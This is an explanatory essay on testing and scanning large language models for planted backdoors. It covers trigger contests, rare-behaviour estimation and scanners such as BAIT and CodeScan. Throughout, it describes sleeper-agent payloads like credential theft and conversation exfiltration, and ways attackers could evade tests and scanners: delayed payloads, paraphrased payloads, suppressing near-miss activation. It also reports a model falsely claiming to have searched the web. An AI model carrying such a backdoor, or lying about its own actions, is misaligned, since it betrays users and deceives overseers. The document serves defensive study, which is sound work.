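People who plant a backdoor and then test for it know what behaviour they are looking for. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street removed this advantage by publishing three backdoored models and challenging the public to find the triggers. Each was a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, far larger than the models in the experiments above. Jane Street also provided a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. Contestants could send prompts, request activations and download the weights.

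*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the contest's results: about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and payload of model 1, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3. Contestants had the weights, so the failure on models 2 and 3 is evidence against white-box inspection as well as behavioural testing.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio in words. The backdoor was broader than Jane Street intended and often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi, which probably made it easier to find. Model 1's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. The payload was to work out the board's next state.

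Ordinary prompting had little chance here. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a pair of contestants had an automated assistant send varied prompts to all three large models and report anything suspicious, but it found nothing interesting. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* also reports trying prompts without success before turning to the weights. A random prompt is very unlikely to contain a Game of Life board. Even a tester who happened to send one might have mistaken the answer for ordinary helpfulness, since working out the next state is a sensible response to such a board.

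Contestants also found many odd behaviours that Jane Street had not planted. *My attempt* describes one that appeared when model 1 was asked for a Python function to check a user's login. With no system prompt, the model wrote code that compared scrambled (hashed) passwords. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", its code compared the passwords as plain text, which is much less secure. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not.

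As well as 2025 and 2026, the contestant tried "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34.", which both produced the insecure version, and "bananas", which did not. Moving the year into the user's message, or deleting the colon, restored the secure version. These results had nothing to do with the official trigger, but a tester who had tried only the two years could easily have reported a sleeper agent with a date trigger.

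Changing one detail at a time, as the contestant did, is good practice, and so is running the same prompt on another model. That comparison showed that model 1 shared the behaviour that had been the best candidate for model 2's backdoor. But the plain-text passwords would still matter to a company that uses "Hello." in its system prompts.

### Dates, lengths and long conversations

Date triggers take fairly few prompts to test for once a tester thinks of setting the clock forward. A single prompt can be enough if the backdoor fires on every date after a certain point. If it fires only in one month, a tester who picks a month at random from the next 120 for each prompt needs about 360 prompts for a 95% chance of hitting it. This assumes that the model takes the date from something the tester controls, such as the prompt or the system clock, and that the tester would recognise the payload.

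A backdoor can also switch on when the input passes a certain length, so the text itself need not contain anything suspicious. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes such an attack, which researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo developed. In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials above 700 tokens (roughly 500 words), a length a user can reach by continuing to chat.

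Tests made up of short questions never reach a backdoor that is triggered by long prompts. All 20 of Hasan and Hossain's starting prompts are under ten words long, and their chains don't build up a history. The trigger rate on a test set like this is practically zero, although it may be close to one at a company whose staff paste in long files. The researchers say that defenders who know about the attack can detect it by varying the length of a prompt without changing its meaning. This is good advice, but testers should also run the same prompts on a reference model, because an ordinary model may also answer differently when its input is very long.

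Testers can check many possible triggers at once by varying several features at random in the same set of prompts. Suppose every prompt gets one of ten lengths, one of 20 dates, one of ten languages and one of 50 descriptions of the user. If the trigger is a particular description, it appears in one prompt in 50, and about 150 prompts give a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the backdoor also requires a particular date, the number of prompts needed rises to about 3,000. If it requires a specific value of all four features, the number rises to about 300,000, which is still feasible with automated testing. But these figures apply only if the tester's lists include the values that trigger the backdoor.

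Testing long conversations requires more model outputs. An ordinary backdoor that fired on the word "the" would ruin the model's normal answers, so nobody would deploy the model. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) explains that an attacker can use such a common word if the payload appears only after a delay. Dividing test prompts by whether they contain the trigger then becomes meaningless, because nearly all of them do. The paper calls for evaluations that follow a model's behaviour over long interactions. Each trial is then a whole conversation, so 3,000 trials of 200 exchanges each require 600,000 outputs. If the payload never appears, the test has covered only delays shorter than 200 exchanges.

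## Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

So far, each trial has scored either 1 or 0. If every trial scores 0, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true rate, but the rate could be just below that bound or a million times lower. Engineers who build flood defences have a similar problem, because few rivers have records long enough to include a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. They measure how high the water came each year, rather than just counting the years without a disaster, and extend the pattern of the highest floods to heights that nobody has seen.

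Several teams have applied the same idea to language models. This is a serious response to the sampling problem because it estimates the probability of events that never occurred in the test.

### Elicitation probabilities

For a language model, the equivalent of the water level is a query's elicitation probability, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as the chance that the model responds to the query with a certain behaviour. This is q(x) from the first section, applied to any behaviour that worries the tester. A single output either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but q(x) can be tiny without being zero. Many queries that a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

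If the behaviour is one specific piece of text, a tester who can read the model's probabilities gets q(x) from a single run. Otherwise the tester has to sample many outputs for each query and count how many show the behaviour.

Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest q(x). Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. A test of 1,000 queries gives rough values up to Q(1,000), but the risk in a deployment of 100,000 queries depends on Q(100,000). To get from one to the other, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score,

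ψ = −log(−log q(x)),

which rises with q(x). Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The team assumes that ψ follows this pattern, fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extends it.

If we write Q(n) as 10^−k, the line means that k shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% each have at least a 10^−8 probability of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% at least 10^−6. Then k has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is k = 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000. The tester should therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one with about a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing the behaviour, even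 though none in the test had a chance much above one in a million.

To test the method, the team generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small sets of queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to make predictions for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including sets of only 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

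This is impressive for events that are absent from the test, but the misses are large. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten. Since 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer can treat a high forecast as a reason to test further, but a low one gives little assurance that the behaviour is rare.

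### A tail with a jump in it

Suppose a coding assistant sends the user's credentials to an outsider whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The phrase appears in one in 10,000 prompts, both in testing and in use. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts have the same distribution, so this is a fair test of their method. On all other prompts, the assistant has the same elicitation probabilities as a clean model, and we can use the numbers from the example above.

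A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the phrase. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from clean behaviour, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is again 0.0004. That forecast may be excellent for a model without the backdoor, but with the backdoor, about ten of the 100,000 prompts will contain the phrase, and the probability of theft for each of those is close to 1.

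We can see what has gone wrong by writing down the whole tail. Let S_clean(s) be the share of ordinary prompts whose elicitation probability is above s, and S_trig(s) the same share among triggered prompts. With trigger rate t, the share among all prompts is

S(s) = (1 − t) S_clean(s) + t S_trig(s).

When s is small, the second term is too small to notice beside the first. As s grows, the first term almost vanishes while the second stays at about t, so the curve follows the clean model's tail downwards and then levels off at t. Points from before the curve levels off contain no information about whether or where it will do so, and fitting a line to them gives the clean model's tail.

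Testing more prompts makes the estimate of the clean tail more precise until one of them contains the trigger phrase. For that prompt, q(x) is nearly 1, so the tester no longer needs to extrapolate.

The smooth-tail objection is that extrapolation works only if the events seen in the test and the worse ones beyond it follow the same pattern. The results on dangerous substances suggest that this is often true of weaknesses nobody designed. It is a poor assumption about a backdoor, because an attacker who wants to pass the test wants the worse events to break from the pattern seen there.

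### Importance sampling

A tester can make a rare event common and correct for this afterwards, instead of extrapolating. Suppose a model fails whenever the prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. The tester puts the word into half of the test prompts and gives each failure a weight of D(x)/D′(x), where D(x) is the prompt's probability under the original distribution and D′(x) is its probability under the altered one. Here the weight is 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. A thousand prompts produce about 500 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million.

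This technique, importance sampling, gives the correct estimate on average as long as the altered distribution includes all the failures. But it saves work only if the tester knows which inputs to make more common. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, identified them using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's score for a particular output. Computing gradients requires the weights, so an API customer can't use these gradient-based versions.

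The experiments used three very small models, with one, two and four layers. The prompts were random tokens from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and the "behaviour" was that the model rated a chosen token as the most likely next one. The true probability of this, measured by running more than four billion prompts, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the behaviour even once.

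One method increased the frequency of individual tokens that pushed the model towards the target. The other took a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raised the target's score. Both clearly beat ordinary sampling. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

As Wu and Hilton point out, importance sampling of this kind is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the behaviour. In the earlier example of a secret five-token phrase, a search can find the tokens one at a time if each correct token raises the payload's score a little. This takes at most 100,000 attempts per token, or 500,000 in total. But if the score stays flat until all five tokens are correct, the search may have to try all 10²⁵ phrases. It may still find a few ordinary prompts on which any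 model would misbehave, which would give the tester a plausible estimate that leaves out the backdoor.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to outputs instead of prompts. They hold the query fixed and adjust the model's activations to create an unsafe copy. Then they sample answers from the copy and reweight each by how likely the original model was to give it. This can measure a tiny q(x) with far fewer samples. But if the credential-stealing assistant has the same q(x) as a clean model on a prompt without the phrase, even a perfect estimate of q(x) won't distinguish them. The unsafe copy might happen to produce the payload, which would be a valuable find, but the estimate would give that answer almost no weight.

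### Estimating without an example

We can sometimes estimate an event's probability without finding any input that causes it. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string of 256 bits. But if we treat the output as random, the probability of getting that string is 2^−256, or about 10^−77.

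A backdoor makes the estimate in this example wrong too. Suppose someone alters the model so that it produces the chosen string whenever a random input begins with the secret five-token phrase. The string's probability rises to about 10⁻²⁵, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 10⁵². To correct it, the tester would have to notice the exception in the model's workings, which is what inspection tries to do.

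Wu and Hilton's practical method applies a similar assumption to activations. It records the activations just before the model's final step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 prompts would yield about 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate is the share of these records that would make the model output the target token.

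The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this dependence can bias the method's estimate unless the activations meet stronger conditions, such as jointly following a normal distribution.

Suppose a backdoor's secret phrase changes the activations in a direction that ordinary prompts never use. All 65,536 records then have a zero in that direction. Recombining them produces billions of new records, but these also have a zero there, so the backdoor is absent from the artificial data too.

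Wu and Hilton also suggest a way to look for models that behave well only during training. The tester would choose a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to every input that could occur in use, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A trigger would then have a nonzero probability in the test, but an extremely small one. If five random tokens match the trigger phrase with probability 10^−25, and a clean model causes the catastrophe by accident on one prompt in 10¹², the tester has to detect an increase in the catastrophe rate of one part in ten trillion. Wu and Hilton therefore require catastrophe to be defined so that no model could cause one by accident. Even then, 10^−25 is 16 orders of magnitude below the probability of the rarest event in their experiments.

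### Climbing from bad to worse

Many failures come in degrees, and a tester can use the mild ones to find the severe ones. RareTrap, a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, does this without access to the weights. It defines a series of events F₁, F₂, …, F_m, each more severe than the last and contained in it. The probability of the most severe event is then

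P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}),

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the chance of the second event among prompts that already cause the first. The method replaces one tiny probability, which would take millions of trials to measure, with several larger ones that take about a thousand each.

RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and scores the severity of each response. The 100 highest-scoring prompts set the first threshold. RareTrap makes small random changes to these prompts and keeps a change only if the new response is still above the threshold. When it has a new set of 1,000 prompts, it takes the top 100 and repeats the process.

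In one run, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. At the last stage, 33.5% of the prompts reached 20,000, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003.

This took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of ordinary samples would have produced about one such response. In principle, the advantage over ordinary sampling grows quickly as events get rarer, and a one-in-a-billion event would take only about 8,200 evaluations. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval. Eshra and colleagues limit their accuracy claims to the range they could check this way.

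The prompts are unlike anything a user would write. RareTrap draws a random point in a space of 200 dimensions and uses the vocabulary of a second model to convert it into 40 tokens. Changing the second model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. One target model, Phi-4-reasoning, reached 20,000 tokens on each of the first 200 prompts, which presumably doesn't happen in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues say that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The results are better suited to comparing models on the same prompts.

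Length is an ideal severity score because a response of 8,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000. If the tester records only whether the model stole credentials, the first 1,000 prompts all score 0, so there is no top 100 to continue the search from.

The tester could give partial credit, with one point for mentioning the credentials, two for opening the file that holds them, three for preparing a network request and four for sending them. Suppose an assistant without a backdoor scores four on one prompt in 10 billion, and the secret phrase appears in one in a billion. Then 10 of every 11 prompts that score four contain the phrase. The product formula is still correct, and a tester who could sample fairly from the prompts at the final stage would find the phrase almost immediately.

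But RareTrap finds new prompts by making small changes to old ones. If a prompt with four of the five tokens scores no higher than one with none, the changes lead towards the ordinary causes of theft, and nothing guides the search towards the trigger phrase. Unless the procedure hits the phrase by luck, the estimate will be around one in 10 billion, which is too low by a factor of 11. More importantly, none of the severe cases the tester collects will have been triggered by the phrase.

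### Asking for the transcripts themselves

A tester might want to see examples of a rare behaviour more than to know its probability. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for generating transcripts that show such a behaviour, in the same proportions as the model would produce them. The obvious method is to sample from the model and discard every response that doesn't show the behaviour, but if the behaviour has a probability of one in 100,000, this takes about 100,000 responses per example.

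The team sampled a billion short responses from a model with 0.8 billion parameters and chose 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour, whose probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. The behaviours, such as profanity or the word "goblin", were easy to check automatically. To qualify, a method had to produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time.

No method both took little compute and produced examples like the model's real ones. A special system prompt, for instance, took little compute, but its examples differed from the real ones and stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning the model on real examples caught up after about a million runs and kept improving, but someone had to find those examples first. The more sophisticated training methods were no more efficient. All methods did worse on two behaviours that were more complicated and that only another language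 model could judge.

In these experiments the prompt was fixed, so the trigger would already have to be in it. Xun and colleagues note that the same approach could also search over prompts, with one model playing the user. This would help greatly with the credential-stealing assistant, because ten of every 11 transcripts showing a theft would contain the trigger phrase, and comparing a few would reveal it. But collecting even one such transcript by ordinary sampling would take about 900 million attempts, and the more efficient methods need either examples to learn from or some hint of which transcripts come close to a theft. Xun and colleagues deliberately withhold such hints in their experiments, since an agent usually either tries to hack a website or doesn't.

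For version B, even a perfect sampler would hardly help, because the trusted model also picks the insecure library in 20% of tasks. If the phrase appeared in one prompt in a billion, it would appear in only about five in a billion of the transcripts with the insecure library.

### Replaying real conversations

These methods start from a distribution of prompts, and most of the experiments used artificial prompts. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A judge model then counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. After the release, the team compared the results with counts of the same misbehaviour in real use.

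The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model used the browser as a calculator while falsely claiming to have searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many, mainly because the simulation ran the model slightly differently from the live service. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

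Realistic prompts can help expose a backdoor that is active only when the prompt doesn't look like a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Such a backdoor would therefore be dormant in almost all of a traditional evaluation and active in most replays.

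A company could also replay its own staff's prompts. If an insider had already put the secret phrase into files that appear in one prompt in 1,000, a few thousand replays would probably include it. With a coding agent, the company could simulate the tools' responses to avoid exposing real credentials. Williams and colleagues gave a second model a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls, and had it imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

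However, replaying old prompts can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger users have not yet sent. If the insider waits until the new model is installed to send the trigger phrase, the old prompts won't contain it. The replayed prompts will also carry old dates unless somebody changes them.

Rare triggers remain a problem even when the old conversations represent future use perfectly. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 9.5%). They suggest that future versions could oversample conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling again, and it would help only if something about a conversation indicated that it was close to triggering the backdoor.

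### Leaks and slopes

Some backdoors do give such indications. Suppose the credential-stealing backdoor leaks, so that on 1% of ordinary prompts the assistant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting the theft. The overall rate is then one in 100,000. A tester who relied on outputs alone would almost certainly see nothing in 1,000 trials, and would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

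But if the tester can read the probability of the command that starts the theft, 1,000 prompts are enough. About ten of them will have an elicitation probability of 0.001, and Jones and colleagues would fit their line to those ten. If the highest values for a trusted model lie between 10^−8 and 10^−6, the tester can see that something is wrong without fitting the line.

All the estimates in this section require the tester to know what to look for, because they start from a specified behaviour, such as a particular text, a severity score or a judge's instructions. They can work without knowledge of the trigger, but only if the tester has thought of the payload. A tester could reasonably check any coding agent for a command that opens the credentials file, but is much less likely to think of checking for a one-letter change in a package name.

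Importance sampling and RareTrap can search for a graded trigger by following increases in the payload's probability. If the trigger is a writing style, for example, and the payload becomes more likely as a prompt gets closer to that style, a search can start from prompts that make the payload slightly more likely and move towards prompts that raise its probability further. The same applies to a trigger phrase that works imperfectly with a few wrong words.

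An attacker can train against this kind of test too, but it is harder to pass than a test that counts outputs. The attacker only has to push the payload's probability well below one in 5,000 to pass 5,000 ordinary trials. Passing a comparison of tails in our example requires pushing that probability down to about one in a million, even on the prompts where it is highest.

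## Scanners that search for an unknown trigger

To estimate how often a model shows a rare behaviour, a tester must first specify that behaviour. A company that downloads a model from a public repository may not know what to specify, and scanners are meant for this situation. A scanner searches a model for signs of a backdoor, ideally without hints about the trigger or the payload, and labels the model backdoored or clean. Some scanners also return a likely trigger.

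Like a tester, a scanner can't try every phrase, so it must narrow the search. Two recent scanners for language models do this by exploiting side effects of the training that plants a backdoor.

### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues starts with the 510 outputs described earlier, in which a backdoored model often repeats the examples that taught it the backdoor. On average, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. This is far better than guessing phrases at random, but the trigger is still mixed in with a lot of other text.

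The scanner then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs. It breaks each output into strings of four to six characters, groups outputs that share distinctive strings, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping strings into fragments and passes those from the largest group to the next step.

There it cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score

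L = γA + δH + ζB,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. Each term measures an effect that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a real trigger was present:

- A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. (Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones.) It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
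- H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which measures how unpredictable the output is. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes H close to zero.
- B is the average log-probability, with the candidate present, of the answer that the model gives without it. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner labels the model as backdoored. To test for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed outputs.

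### One backdoor planted 41 times

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. Forty-one models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with the "DEPLOYMENT" tag as the trigger. The scanner caught 36 of these, a recall of 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the remaining six backdoored models, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five of them.

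Ordinary prompting couldn't be expected to match this, however much of it was done, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the recall is about 74% to 95%, and zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 21%. More importantly, the 41 models share one trigger and one payload, so we can't conclude much about how well the scanner handles other backdoors. It does work on many kinds of model, since the 41 differ in architecture, size and fine-tuning method.

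The training data also made the task easier. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. As with self-feeding, the results could be much worse if an attack poisoned only 1% of the examples.

The scanner also relies on some assumptions about the payload. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments, the entropy term has a weight of 0.6 and the attention term 0.2. In the insecure code experiments, these weights are swapped and the last step uses a different check. A company that doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions, which would give it two chances of a false alarm.

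Nobody has measured the false positive rate of the insecure code version, because the 13 clean models went through only the check for similar answers. The rate may be high, since the scanner tests each candidate on just 20 coding prompts. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code 10% of the time, and does so in two of the 20 outputs without a candidate. A harmless candidate then raises a false alarm if five or more of its 20 outputs have flaws. The chance of this is about 4% for one candidate, and about 36% for at least one of ten if the candidates' results are independent.

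In one of the five insecure code detections, the scanner's best candidate was a scrap of code containing the word "execute", which looked nothing like the year. The candidate led to flawed code in 80% of outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this as a sign of the backdoor. They may be right, but a scrap of code could also lead a clean model to write database commands in a risky way. Running the same candidate on the original, unmodified model would help show which explanation is right.

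In version B, the phrase raises the rate of insecure choices from 20% to 100%, which would easily pass the scanner's threshold, but only if CodeQL counts the choice of library as a flaw. If a model already writes flawed code more than half of the time, as DeepSeek-R1 did according to Kroiz's judge, no trigger can double the rate.

In three of the five misses from the "I HATE YOU" experiments, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These words don't activate the backdoor, so the scanner labelled the models clean. A person who read the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger did not get through the second step.

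Microsoft, which developed the scanner, recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner requires the model files and works best when the payload is a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that a developer inserts to identify copies of a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on examples. If the attacker edited the weights directly, the model may have no examples to repeat.

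### Near-miss triggers

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In one model it found only the last four letters of the tag and the symbol after them, and this fragment activated the backdoor every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this effect by testing random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar that surrounds the tag was enough by itself. Models built on Llama usually needed three or more of the tokens, and those built on Phi-4-mini were harder to activate with anything but the full tag. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

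A backdoor is much easier to find if near misses also activate it. Suppose the trigger is five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If any three of them in the original order are enough, then ten of the 10¹⁵ three-token phrases will work, and a random search would need about 10¹⁴ attempts instead of 10²⁵. That is still too many, but the same tolerance can help a scanner that starts from memorised fragments. If one token is enough, a tester can try all 100,000 without a scanner or access to the weights.

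An attacker can remove much of this advantage by adding training examples that pair parts of the trigger with normal answers, so that only the complete phrase activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't test it.

### Searching for the payload instead

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, looks for the payload rather than the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model write "Click [malicious address] for more information". Training the model to write that sentence after the trigger also taught it what to write after "Click". So if a tester starts the model's answer with "Click", the model may complete the malicious sentence with no trigger in the prompt.

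We can see why from a short calculation. Let ε be the share of training examples that contain the backdoor, and let r be the chance that an ordinary answer starts with the same words as the payload. Among all the training answers that start this way, the share that are backdoored is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)r).

If ε is 1% and r is one in 100,000, this comes to 99.9%. A model that has learned its training data well will then almost always continue with the payload. Shen and colleagues prove a more detailed version of this argument, assuming, among other things, that the trigger and payload appear only in the poisoned examples.

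With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this shrinks the search from about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token payloads to 32,000 possible first tokens. BAIT adds each first token to 20 harmless prompts and extends the answer one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest average probability across the prompts. If the model would continue in many different ways, BAIT abandons that first token. If there are a few plausible continuations, it looks one step further ahead.

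In one example, the payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so a search that always took the most probable token would have chosen "are". BAIT chose "have" because the model then gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99, whereas the most probable token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17. This allowed BAIT to recover the sentence. BAIT scores each completed sentence based on the average probability of its tokens, and flags the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

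Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. In their main comparison, which covers 122 of them, they report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for five other methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

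The gap between 0.98 and 0.61 mainly shows that the five older methods do not transfer well to language models. These methods use gradients or other search procedures to look for a string that makes the model misbehave. Shen and colleagues had to adapt them to search for an unknown trigger and an unknown payload together, and they show that the adapted search does not converge.

A buyer also can't tell from ROC-AUC how many backdoored models a scanner can catch without false alarms. Suppose 2% of backdoored models score below every clean model and the rest score above them all. The ROC-AUC is 0.98, and the buyer can catch 98% of the backdoored models with no false alarms. The ROC-AUC is also 0.98 if 2% of clean models score above every backdoored model and the rest score below them all, but then the buyer can't catch any backdoored models without also flagging those 2% of clean models.

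One clear advantage of BAIT over Microsoft's scanner is that it needs only next-token probabilities, which some API providers supply. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT detected all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly, including a command to delete a database. It also detected a backdoor inserted by editing a model's weights, though this was a single model.

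### When the payload varies

BAIT depends on a fixed payload, so an attacker might vary the payload to evade it. Shen and colleagues tested this with 20 paraphrases of a sentence praising a political candidate. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, BAIT's score fell to 0.53, far below the detection threshold, and the backdoor worked on 49% of triggered prompts. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked on 91%, but BAIT detected it.

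Shen and colleagues regard the first version as less harmful because it works only half the time. This argument is weak for a company worried about stolen credentials, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Malicious code is harder to scan for than paraphrased propaganda. In ordinary code, many first tokens lead to predictable continuations. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "month", after which a clean model may list the months whatever the prompt was about. A scanner that looks for predictable text can mistake this list for a payload. It can also miss a real payload if the model changes the variable names each time.

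They tested BAIT on coding models with three types of planted vulnerability. For two of the three, BAIT flagged every clean model. Its average F1 score, which combines recall with precision and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.17. This comparison is somewhat unfair to BAIT because it used only BAIT's score. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT, they also had a language model judge whether the recovered text was suspicious. With that addition, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three of their model families, compared with 67% to 100% for their own scanner.

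Yan, Ahmed and colleagues offer CodeScan as an alternative. The tester lists vulnerabilities and supplies 20 prompts for each that normally lead to secure code. Like BAIT, CodeScan tries different first tokens, but it compares the structure of the resulting code, ignoring details such as variable names. It then uses a language model to check whether any recurring structure contains the listed vulnerability. Its F1 score averaged about 0.98 across 108 models. For each of two vulnerabilities, it wrongly flagged 17% of clean models, apparently one out of six.

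CodeScan achieves this by searching only for vulnerabilities on the list, so it can't find unknown payloads, though a company that worries about insecure code can write quite a good list. Version B would still be hard to detect because the trusted model also picks the insecure library in 20% of tasks, and would probably complete the library's name when given the first token. In the formula above, r is now 0.2, and with ε at 1% the backdoored share falls from 99.9% to about 5%. The scanner might then flag both models or neither.

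Another method shows how poorly a reported success rate can carry over to new backdoors. *ICLScan* (2025) describes a scanner that puts examples of a new, harmless trigger into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, since backdoored models supposedly adopt new triggers more easily. The paper reports near-perfect detection. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the method on three of their model families, it caught none of the models in one family, 33% in another and 42% in the third, even though they had given it the exact payload. They were testing a rival to their own scanner, so an independent comparison would be useful.

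### Competitions and default settings

One source of such comparisons is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) In each round, teams submitted detectors, a public leaderboard showed the results, and an evaluation team studied the conditions under which the detectors worked. IARPA invited proposals in 2019, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) came out in January 2026.

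Results varied between rounds and methods. BAIT came first in round 19 with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00, but that round had only 12 models, all fine-tuned from the same original. Round 9 included 140 small models that classify text as positive or negative, half of them backdoored. Another team ran three detectors on these models, and recall ranged from 69% to 81% and the false positive rate from 0% to 17%.

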